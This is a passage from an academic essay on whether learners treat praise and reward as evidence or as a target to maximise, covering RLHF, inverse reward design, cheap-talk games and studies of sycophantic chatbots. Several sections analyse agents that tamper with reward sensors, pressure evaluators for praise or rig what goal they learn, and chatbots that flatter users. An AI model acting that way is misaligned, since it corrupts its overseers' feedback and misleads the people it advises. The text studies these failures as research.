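The contrast between interpreting praise and maximising it may seem to disappear in the training of language models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its texts score highly with the reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the usual version of this second step amounts to Bayesian updating, although it looks like plain reward maximisation. If they are right, a learner that maximises reward may already be using the reward as evidence.

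### From reward to posterior

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes text x, and r(x) the reward for that text. A model that maximised only its average reward would end up writing the highest-scoring text and nothing else. Korbak and colleagues point out that nobody would want this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and choose the policy π that maximises

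J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals π₀ and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

To find the best policy, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z. If we put this into J(π), the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

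J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π*(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So π* is the best policy.

The formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. Suppose a learner initially writes two versions of a function, A and B, equally often. If A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and β is 1, the best policy writes A with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. A learner who used Ho and colleagues' evaluator model, with their β also at 1, would reach the same probability by inference, because praise of +1 would multiply her odds that A is right by e. If she then wrote each version as often as she thought it right, her behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of the learner who maximises reward.

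The two also match when praise is indiscriminate. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every exp(r(x)/β), and therefore Z, by exp(c/β), so the optimum π* stays the same. Likewise, a learner gains no information from a reviewer who is known to write "Good" under everything. A real training run takes a limited number of noisy steps and may not reach the optimum, which matters for models trained on random rewards.

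The agreement isn't complete, though. Suppose a reviewer who praises 90% of working code and 10% of broken code happens to praise both A and B. The maximiser still writes each half the time. The evidence-using learner has no reason to prefer either version, but if she started out 50% confident that each one works, she is now 90% confident that each one does.

### What the evidence is about

Korbak and colleagues' appendix derives the formula from Bayes' rule. It introduces a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimality", and defines

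P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x))

with rewards of zero or below, so that the right-hand side is a probability. In their example, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose a model writes two replies equally often, and one is 90% likely to be inoffensive and the other 30%. Given that a reply is inoffensive, the chance that it is the first one is 75%. A developer could get the same result by letting the model write freely and keeping 90% of the first kind of reply and 30% of the second.

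This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but the unknown in it is which text the model will write. The prior π₀ is how often the model writes each text, not how confident anyone is that the text is good. The developer supposes that O = 1 to define the behaviour she wants, and no one has observed it. The reward function is already known and takes the place of the likelihood, so the calculation needs no evaluator model. The code-review learner's problem is harder because she has only a word and must work out what it implies about the code and the reviewer.

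The form of the equation also proves little, because almost any change in behaviour can be written that way. Suppose a programmer who used to write A and B equally often spills coffee on her keyboard, and now writes A 73% of the time because it needs fewer of the sticky keys. If we define r(x) as the logarithm of the ratio of her new frequency of writing x to her old one, her new habits are a "posterior" with her old habits as the prior, even though the coffee gave her no evidence in favour of A.

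Korbak and colleagues have another argument for their view. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades a model's writing, whereas some methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as the standard method. They infer that the standard method works because it moves the model towards the target. This is a good reason not to describe the training as pure reward maximisation, but it doesn't make the target a rational learner's belief about anything.

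Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the process as conditioning a model on "evidence about human preferences". The derivation doesn't support so strong a claim. People's preferences enter earlier, when developers train the reward model, and Korbak and colleagues take that stage as given. They note that the reward model is only a proxy, and they cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Those figures would be useful for interpreting the annotators' choices, but they affect the formula for π* only if they have already affected r.

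### Repeated and unreliable praise

Now suppose the learner hears "Good" ten times about version A. If each "Good" adds 1 to A's reward, the total is 10, and with β at 1 the best policy writes A with probability exp(10)/(exp(10) + 1), or 0.99995. A learner who treats the verdicts as evidence should first ask where they came from. If a fault in the website posted one verdict ten times, the last nine were certain to follow the first whether or not A was right, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 0.73.

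The learner may not know whether the verdicts are copies. If any independent reviewer would praise the right version 73% of the time and the wrong one 27% of the time, praise from that reviewer has the same likelihood ratio of about e.

| How the learner treats ten "Good"s | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Adds them up as reward | 0.99995 |
| As evidence, certain that they are independent | 0.99995 |
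| As evidence, with a 1% chance that they are copies | 0.95 |
| As evidence, with a 50% chance that they are copies | 0.74 |
| As evidence, certain that they are copies | 0.73 |

A small suspicion that the reviews are copies has a large effect because ten independent reviewers would rarely be unanimous. A learner who started out 50% sure that they were copies would end up 96% sure.

A trainer could avoid the problem by averaging the ten rewards, which would keep the maximiser at 0.73. But averaging would also keep it at 0.73 if the verdicts came from ten independent reviewers, when the right answer would be 0.99995. The trainer therefore has to know whether the verdicts are independent before she can choose between adding and averaging.

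The reliability of the source raises a similar difficulty. In the earlier example, "Good" took the learner from 50% to 90% if she was sure the reviewer was responsive, but only to 58% if she thought this 20% likely. A maximiser that receives +1 goes to 73% in both cases. The trainer could make the maximiser match the evidence-using learner by setting the rewards to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, about 2.2 and 0.32. But the trainer would then have to work out those ratios, so the interpreting would happen before the reward reached the learner.

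Even well-chosen rewards can go out of date. If the learner finds out that the careful reviewer never opened her file, she should return to 50%. But under the formula for π*, a reward that the maximiser has already received stays the same unless the trainer changes it.

### Treating a reward function as an observation

In some designs the reward is evidence, because the designers specify what it is evidence of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that maximises the function as written may later drive into lava.

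Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the function Alice wrote as an observation about the one she intended. They assume that

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × intended reward from following the written function in the test environment)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. She would be equally likely to write this function whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava or didn't care about lava, because both would lead to the same behaviour in a place without any. Suppose a shortcut through lava would save Alice 2 points, and the robot starts out 50% sure that the lava would lose her 10. The omission of lava from her function has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the robot stays at 50%. The shortcut is then worth 2 − 0.5 × 10, or −3, on average, so the robot goes round. The researchers' own robots planned more cautiously, avoiding routes whose value was uncertain.

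Adding a constant to every route's value makes no difference in this model either. If every route were worth 5 points more, Alice's choice would be no more probable, so her choice doesn't support that hypothesis.

The paper also helps explain why copies of a reward function should not count as separate evidence. In its approximate method, the robot behaves as if it had watched Alice demonstrate the task β times. Treating ten copies of her function as ten observations would in effect multiply β by ten, and the robot would trust her design far more than her skill justified. By contrast, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that a designer writes independently for several environments. Each function can add information, because a mistake or omission that makes no difference in one environment may matter in another.

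### Causing praise

Repetition and reliability concern praise that simply arrives. The two learners differ more sharply when they can affect whether it arrives.

A rational learner can expect feedback to change her mind, but she can't expect it to change her mind in a particular direction. For any hypothesis H,

P(H) = P(H | "Good") × P("Good") + P(H | "Bad") × P("Bad")

This holds because H can be true along with either "Good" or "Bad", and the probabilities of those two cases add up to P(H). The rule is called conservation of expected evidence. In the original code-review example, the learner had a 66% chance of hearing "Good", which would raise her probability for H to 82%, and a 34% chance of hearing "Bad", which would lower it to 18%. The average weighted by those chances is 60%, where she started.

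*When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) gives conditions under which an investigator could not design an experiment that was certain to lower her probability for a hypothesis.

The rule applies only to the learner's own expectations. A colleague who knows that the function is broken should expect the review to lower the learner's confidence to 37% on average, because the reviewer will probably write "Bad". *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* makes a similar point with a die. Alice is 10% sure that the die is loaded so that 5 comes up one time in five, and in fact it is. Four times out of five she will see another number, and her confidence will fall to 9.6%. A 5 will raise it to 11.8%, so on average her confidence will end up a little above 10%, closer to the truth.

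Now suppose the learner can beg the reviewer to be nice. If she does, he will write "Good" on 99% of working functions and 95% of broken ones, up from 90% and 30%. Her chance of praise rises from 66% to 97%, so a reward maximiser would beg. But the praise would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, and would raise her confidence that the code works from 60% to 61%. The average information in the review would fall from 0.29 bits to 0.011, so a learner who wants to know whether her code works would do better not to beg.

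This protection depends on her model of the evaluator. If she doesn't realise that her pleading affected the verdict, she will give the praise full weight and update to 82%. The rule also doesn't stop her from begging for other reasons, such as enjoying praise or needing it for a promotion.

### Learners that are unsure of their goals

Conservation of expected evidence seems to offer a way to build machines that don't manipulate their evaluators. A machine could treat feedback as evidence about what it ought to want. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed agents of this kind, called value learners. They assign probabilities to utility functions, which give each outcome a value, and revise those probabilities as they act and observe.

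*Value learners & wireheading*, an online commentary on Dewey's proposal, illustrates it with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone should go to the customer's home if he is at home and to his office if he is at work, and it can find out where he is with a little effort. A value learner checks first, because it judges the plan by the goals it will have after checking. A drone that judged the plan by its present mixture of goals would have no reason to check, since both destinations would be equally good.

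According to the commentary, a value learner with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately make one goal more probable. But its author worries about designs in which people supply the updates and the machine can influence those people. The commentary suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains, and considering the design faulty if the machine would gain by pressing it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how easily a learner that treats rewards as evidence can turn back into a reward maximiser. The paper's agent uses each reward to infer the utility function of the person it is supposed to serve. After receiving reward r in some state, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to that state, so the state's expected utility is also r. If the agent can choose any action, it will therefore rank its options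 exactly as a reward maximiser would.

This is harmless as long as the reward is accurate, but Everitt and Hutter give a chess example in which the agent can tamper with its reward sensor. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the principal values a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that he values it at +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without tampering, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also set the sensor to show +1 and then lose. A reward of +1 for losing is consistent only with the principal valuing a loss at +1, so the agent becomes certain that he does and values the plan at +1.

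The agent's reasoning is not fully Bayesian. Before it acts, it can predict that its probability for the second utility function will rise from one third to 1, which conservation of expected evidence rules out. A rational learner who had rigged the sensor would expect to see +1 whatever the principal wanted, so her probability would stay at one third. The agent goes wrong because its evaluator model leaves out its own tampering. Everitt and Hutter's result therefore shows that calling a reward "evidence" achieves nothing if the learner ignores how the reward was produced, but it doesn't remove the difference between evidence and reward.

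Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the rewards it predicts match those it would expect from its beliefs about the principal. Tampering fails this test because the agent predicts +1 with certainty but sees only a one-third chance that the principal values a loss at +1. They prove that under the permitted actions, the expected posterior equals the prior. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where holding up a picture of milk would be cheating. Seeing milk should change one's belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

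In the simulation, with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, the reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and a designer must still find suitable starting probabilities.

### Rigged learning

Over a longer series of actions, a learner can steer what it learns without tampering with a sensor. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed the idea with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts the first parent's answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal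 to satisfy, so the child can get a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor.

If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The learning is then riggable, meaning the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with.

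A learner can also influence some processes that it cannot rig. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent receives the goal of winning for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it wants its opponent to win. The chance of ending up with each goal is still one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

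The researchers simulated the career example on a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Money lies next to the starting square on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The father is one step away and the mother two. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They then compared the ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

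| What the learner expects | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Score of the comparison learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks neither and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The first two results are particularly odd for something that is supposed to be learning. In one, the learner accepts a loss to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the other, it knows what the answer would be and avoids hearing it. A Bayesian who trusted both parents and was certain they would both say "doctor" would already believe that medicine was the right goal.

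Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any process for learning a reward uninfluenceable. If an agent has to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it has to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the message. But they concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everyday praise is much like this, because reviewers and parents respond to what the learner does, and the learner can charm them.

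### Behavioural tests

Experiments on people or machines could test these differences. The learner has to believe what the experimenter says about the evaluator, and some results will have more than one explanation. For example, someone may avoid a harsh review because it would hurt, but still interpret it correctly if she reads it. A learner may also use praise in both ways at once, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction.

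1. Show the learner one "Good" or ten, and explain that the ten are copies of a single judgement. If she treats praise as evidence, the copies should make no difference. If she adds it up as reward, they should strengthen her preference for the praised option. Ten independent verdicts should move both kinds of learner.
2. Give the same praise from a careful reviewer and from one who praises everything. An evidence-using learner should respond only to the careful one. A maximiser should respond equally if both kinds of praise are equally rewarding.
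3. After the praise, reveal that the reviewer never opened the file. An evidence-using learner should go back to her earlier opinion of the work, while a maximiser should carry on as long as she expects more praise for doing so.
4. Let the learner pay to make the reviewer write "Good" whatever the work is like. Only a learner who wants praise for itself, or for what it brings, has a reason to pay.
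5. Charge for a verdict that the learner can already predict with certainty. An evidence-using learner should decline. A maximiser should buy it if it is favourable and worth more to her than the price, and so should a learner like the child in the career example, whose goal depends on hearing the words.
6. Before an important decision, offer a free review from someone reliable who will probably disapprove. An evidence-using learner should accept, because the verdict may improve her decision. A maximiser who finds blame costly should refuse unless the review would help her to earn enough praise later.
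7. Move the learner to a situation that the evaluator never considered, like the robot's first encounter with lava. A learner who treats the old rewards as evidence should recognise that they may not apply and act cautiously or ask. A maximiser should go on following the reward rule as written.

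## When praise carries no information

Praise gives a learner no information if she considers it equally likely whatever the truth turns out to be. The formula P(w | F) / P(w) = P(F | w) / P(F), which showed why feedback usually changes some belief, also gives the exact condition for it to change none. As before, w is a combination of facts about the work and the evaluator. Suppose that

P(F | w) = c

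for every combination to which the learner gives a probability above zero, where c is the same number each time. P(F) is an average of these probabilities, so it is also c, and therefore P(w | F) = P(w). All her probabilities stay where they were.

Praise carries no information only if it is equally likely whatever is true of the work and of the evaluator's wants and habits. If we care only about the learner's opinion of her code, P("Good" | works) need only equal P("Good" | broken). That can happen even when she learns something else from the praise, as with the reviewer who was equally likely to be honest or contrarian.

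One message can meet the condition while others from the same reviewer don't. Suppose a busy reviewer tosses a coin for each submission. On heads she writes "Good" without reading the code, and on tails she reads it and reports accurately that it works or is broken. "Good" has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the code works, so the learner gets no information from it. But if the learner initially thought the code was 50% likely to work, the review gives half a bit on average, because half the time the learner finds out whether it works. The average is zero only if every possible response, including silence, meets the condition.

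F also has to include everything the learner notices. If a website displays "Good" under every program but takes longer when the tests fail, the learner can infer the result from the delay.

### Constant praise, lotteries and certainty

The condition holds with c = 1 if the learner knows that the praise always comes. She will usually have to learn this from experience. Suppose half of her functions work and she can't test them. She thinks a new reviewer is equally likely to praise everything or to be selective, praising 90% of working functions and 10% of broken ones. The first "Good" raises her confidence in her function from 50% to 63%. After ten "Good"s, she thinks the chance that the reviewer is selective is about one in a thousand, and the eleventh raises her confidence in her latest function from 50% to only 50.02%. With further praise, this figure gets closer to 50% but never reaches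 it.

In a lottery, c is the chance of drawing praise. The learner has to believe that the lottery decides her feedback, which is easiest if she runs it herself. For example, she could put ten slips marked "Good" and ten marked "Bad" in a bag, then draw one after handing in her function.

Feedback also carries no information if the learner is already certain of everything it depends on, which includes the teacher's standards as well as the quality of the work. The student whose teacher congratulated him on an easy problem knew that his answer was right, but to learn nothing from her praise he would also have to know that she congratulates everyone who solves it.

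### Babbling

Praise can also become uninformative because of what the evaluator wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies signalling games in which the sender, who knows the state, and the receiver, who has to act, may want different things. Economists call the message "cheap talk" if it affects payoffs only through the receiver's response.

Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what she knows and the receiver ignores it. Wolitzky (2024) calls this a babbling equilibrium in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes. Neither player can do better by changing her behaviour alone. For example, a learner has no reason to read a reviewer's verdicts if they carry no information, and the reviewer has no reason to make them informative if the learner never reads them.

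In some games, no equilibrium is informative. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the receiver chooses between two actions, and the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one. Suppose the developer of a piano app wants users to keep practising, however well or badly they play. If users practised longer after "Good" than after "Bad", the developer would show "Good" to everyone, and users who understood this would ignore the feedback.

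If the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree, the sender can convey some information. Sobel and Crawford found that in this case the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Under their assumptions, communication can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike.

Wolitzky works through a case that also fits a kind reviewer. The quality of a function is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reviewer knows the quality, and the learner has to estimate it. The learner wants an accurate estimate, while the reviewer wants it to be too high by an amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the learner's estimate and the one they want.

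Suppose the reviewer writes "Bad" below some cut-off x and "Good" above it. The learner's best estimate is then x/2 after "Bad" and (1 + x)/2 after "Good". When a function is at the cut-off, the reviewer wants the learner to estimate x + b. She must be indifferent between the two words there, so x + b must be halfway between the two estimates, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

| Reviewer's bias (b) | Cut-off | Estimate after "Bad" | Estimate after "Good" | Information in the verdict |
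|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

As the reviewer's bias grows, praise becomes more common and moves the learner's estimate less. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the only equilibrium left is babbling, where reviews carry no information about the code, even though the reviewer knows exactly how good it is and would prefer the learner to have some idea.

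At smaller biases babbling is still an equilibrium, but small changes to the model can eliminate it. Suppose b is 0.1 and the function is worthless. The reviewer would like an estimate of 0.1, but a learner who ignores her will settle on 0.5. She would do better if she could convince the learner that the function is worthless, because an estimate of 0 is closer to the one she wants. Wolitzky describes a 2008 result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that rules out equilibria of this kind if lying carries even a tiny penalty, or if there is a tiny chance that the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always believes the message. (They also assume that better work never gets a worse message or a lower estimate.) In this example, only the most informative equilibrium survives. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the reviewer gains nothing by admitting that the code is worthless, so babbling survives.

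### Whose probabilities count

In an equilibrium, each player is right about how the other behaves, but participants in an experiment may be wrong about how the experimenter decides on praise. The table shows what can happen when 60% of functions work and the original reviewer praises 90% of the working ones and 30% of the broken ones.

| How the reviewer decides | What the learner believes | Her confidence after "Good" | Share of praised functions that work |
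|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | The reviewer reads the code | 82% | 82% |
| Reads the code | The reviewer tosses a coin | 60% | 82% |
| Tosses a coin | The reviewer reads the code | 82% | 60% |
| Tosses a coin | The reviewer tosses a coin | 60% | 60% |

The last column describes the praise as the experiment was designed, which the experimenter knows from her own procedure. To explain what the learner does next, the relevant column is the one before it, which describes the praise as the learner sees it. In the third row the praise is random, but the learner may stop looking for faults because she has become more confident, so her behaviour is not evidence that approval works without information.

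Telling the learner about the coin helps only to the extent that she believes it, and participants have some reason to doubt it because psychologists sometimes mislead them.

### Is it still praise?

Suppose an experimenter overcomes all this, and the learner is certain that the "Good" on her screen depends on nothing. One could object that she is no longer receiving praise, because praise expresses an evaluation. If nobody evaluated her work, the word only looks like praise. If somebody did, the word depends on the work and so carries information. On this view, praise can never be free of information.

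Philosophers disagree about what praise is. In his survey *Praise*, Telech (2022) considers whether it is a judgement that someone deserves credit, a way of treating her well, an emotion such as approval or gratitude, or a message addressed to her. He discusses praise for moral actions, but most of the accounts apply well enough to praise for work.

A recording that plays "well done" every five minutes fits none of these accounts of praise. Nobody judges the learner, feels anything about her or addresses her. The account of praise as good treatment comes closest, because some of its defenders say a person can praise an action she doesn't approve of if doing so will encourage others. But Telech says that praise gives someone credit for something, and a timer doesn't give the learner credit, so the objection is right about this case.

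A bonus decided by a coin toss is pleasant and carries no information, but it is not praise. As Telech points out, one can reward people without thinking highly of them. An experimenter could use such a bonus to study how people react to money, but not how they react to approval.

A parent who always approves of a child's drawings might say "lovely" without turning round, much as a recording would, or might look at each drawing and find something in it to like. A child who knows the parent's habits learns equally little about the drawing in either case, but the parent who looks is evaluating it. She might well have disapproved if the child had drawn on the wall. Her approval therefore does depend on what the child did, but it could have been different only in cases that the child already knows did not happen.

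The clearest case is sincere praise for an answer that the learner has already verified. Suppose she has proved a theorem and checked every step. She knows that her teacher reads every proof carefully and says "Good" in the same even tone about every correct one. When he says "Good" about hers, he has evaluated it and means what he says. But the praise had probability 1 under every hypothesis she took seriously, so it changes none of her beliefs about the proof or the teacher.

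Contrary to the objection, praise can depend on the work without informing the person who did it. A classmate who overhears the teacher may learn that the proof is correct, but the student who wrote it already knew. Telech describes a norm on which praise is appropriate only if the praiser can reasonably believe that the person deserves it, and praises her on that basis. The teacher meets this norm, which concerns the praiser's evidence and doesn't require the person praised to be in any doubt.

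A judgement can also convey information without being praise. Telech imagines Satan observing a lawyer who helps an asylum seeker for good reasons. Satan judges that she did the right thing but thinks her a sucker for it. Anyone who trusted his judgement would learn that the act was right, although he has not praised it.

Praise may also have purposes other than informing its recipient. On the communicative account that Telech favours, it invites her to take credit for what she did and to value it together with the praiser. She can welcome the invitation even if she knew it was coming. Holroyd (2024) argues in *Proleptic praise* that praise affirms and entrenches values, and puts pressure on its audience to affirm them too. The teacher's "Good" could do the same for the value of careful proofs, even if everyone in the class had already checked the answer.

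Praise can be free of information when the learner already knows that her answer is right, but real cases will rarely be so simple. For example, she would learn something about the teacher from a slightly warmer tone than usual. An experiment built on this case could show whether praise makes her happier or more persistent, but not how it affects someone who is unsure of her work.

### Flattery from computers

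Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested something close to praise without information. They had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer, which gave each person sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. Even so, they reported better moods and better performance than the generic group, and they thought more highly of the interaction and of the computer. People who received sincere praise responded much like the flattery group.

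A rational learner could enjoy a compliment she knew was empty, so the better moods are easy to explain. The reports of better performance are harder, because someone certain that the praise is unrelated to her work should rate that work as she would have without it. Perhaps some participants slightly doubted what they had been told, or their good mood influenced their answers. The result is about how well people thought they had done, so it doesn't show that flattery improved their performance.

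The study also divided only 41 people into three groups. If the groups were equal, each had 13 or 14 people, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two of them would extend almost 0.8 standard deviations in each direction. The study therefore can't show that sincere praise and flattery have the same effect, only that any difference was too small for it to detect. The comparison with generic feedback has another problem. People may have learned something about the program from the compliments, such as that its designers wanted it to be friendly, so their higher regard for the computer could have been a sensible inference.

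In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra describes his 2006 study, in which computers praised or criticised people for their work on easy or hard tasks. A teacher's praise for an easy success can suggest low expectations, but Mishra's participants took the computer's comments at face value and preferred praise even when the task was easy. He sees this as a sign of how much people want machines to be nice to them. But a learner with an accurate model of the evaluator would respond in roughly the same way, because a simple program has no opinion of her ability and so its praise can't reveal a low one.

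More recent experiments with chatbots have far more participants, but the participants didn't know that the approval was arbitrary. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as justified or as unjustified.

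On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves more in the right than people who received disapproval, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, rated the replies they received as better, and were more inclined to come back for advice. Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

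Agreement alone may not explain those descriptions. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot had taken their side. Participants seem to have expected a neutral adviser and thought they had one. In the published version, approval had a larger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern, because a verdict from a more reliable source has a likelihood ratio further from 1. But the researchers didn't control how objective participants thought the adviser was, so something else about those participants might explain the larger effect.

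In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had, although an AI had written all of them. This made no significant difference to how far the reply changed people's views of the dispute. But knowing that an AI wrote a reply is very different from knowing that its verdict was fixed in advance. According to the earlier version, participants in the live chats learned only at the end that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance. So the approval carried no information about who was right, but to the participants it was the opinion of an adviser that had heard their story.

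Participants still gave the chatbot's approval too much weight if they assumed that chatbots seldom approve. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Even if the models sided with every writer who was in the right, their approval would be only about twice as likely for a writer in the right as for one in the wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.51). Someone who began 50% sure that she was in the right should therefore end up no more than 66% sure. A participant who knew the approving chatbot's instructions should have learned nothing from its approval, though some of its arguments might still have been worth considering.

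Another reason not to read the study as a test of valence is that the replies included arguments, and the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, much as a learner can take a reviewer's silence as approval when the reviewer comments only on faults.

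Participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment rated their performance higher after compliments that they knew to be empty, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted approval that deserved little trust. These results show how people respond to praise, but they aren't evidence for or against the mathematical claim about rational learners. Someone whose opinion changes after empty praise either didn't fully believe that it was empty or didn't follow Bayes' rule.

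### Learners with limited time to think

An ideal learner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points out that real agents also have to take into account the resources that reasoning uses. A remark that carries no information can still change their minds.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information for such learners. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a learner is able to use. The predictive V-information from X to Y is

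I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The learner's surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave it. H_V(Y | X) is her lowest possible average surprise when she predicts Y from X with a rule in the set V, and H_V(Y) is her lowest when she predicts Y without X. If V contains every possible rule, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

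Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information. An enemy's intercepted messages have high mutual information with his plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. An analyst who can't decipher them gets almost no usable information from them. Decryption doesn't increase the mutual information, but it makes the information usable.

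The learner's code is a little like an encrypted message. What is on her screen determines whether the code works, but at a glance she can guess correctly at most 60% of the time. If she traces the loop by hand on the list 3, 4, 5, she gets 7 instead of 12 and knows the code is broken. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives a more dramatic example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned to beat the best human players using only the rules of the game and its own practice. Standard measures of information imply that it gained almost none, because the rules and the training method can be described briefly.

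Suppose a coin toss chooses the word "Bad", and the learner knows that it did. Xu and colleagues prove that if one variable is independent of another, the V-information between them is zero whatever rules the learner can use. The word is independent of her code, so it carries no usable information about the code either. It may still prompt her to trace the loop and find the fault, but everything she learns then comes from the code and her own effort.

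Random blame could easily mislead an experimenter. Suppose 100 learners each write a function and hear a random "Bad". Sixty of the functions work, and each learner starts out 60% confident that theirs does. Half of the learners recheck their code and fix 20 broken functions, so 80 now work. The experimenter might conclude that blame improves performance without giving any information, but a neutral reminder to check might have done just as well.

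The learners' confidence can help show whether they took "Bad" as evidence about their code or only as a prompt to check it. If it only prompted checking, their average confidence in the functions they first submitted should stay at 60%. Of the 50 who checked, 30 are now certain that their function worked and 20 are certain that it didn't, while the other 50 are still at 60%. If they had instead believed that the reviewer read their code, and hadn't checked, all 100 would have fallen to 18%.

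A careful learner would not base her decision to check on a coin flip. If tracing the loop is worth a minute of her time after "Bad", it is also worth a minute after "Good" or before any remark. But people forget to check things, and even an uninformative remark can remind them.

Limited computing power can also make informative praise useless to a learner. Finzi and colleagues note that a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a secret seed, has output that no one with realistic computing power can distinguish from chance without the seed. If a reviewer used such a sequence to decide when to reverse her honest verdicts, a learner with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from enough past verdicts and test results and interpret the next verdict correctly, but to any real learner that verdict would look like a coin toss.

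Xu and colleagues' definition also assumes that the learner can ignore X, so X never makes her predictions worse. The participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment may not have had that ability. Suppose a learner knows that a coin decides the verdict but can't help raising her estimate that the code works to 82% after "Good" and lowering it to 18% after "Bad". Her average surprise on finding out whether the code works is then about 1.39 bits, compared with 0.97 bits if she had never seen the verdict and stayed at 60%.

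## Experiments that separate the effect of a reward from its message

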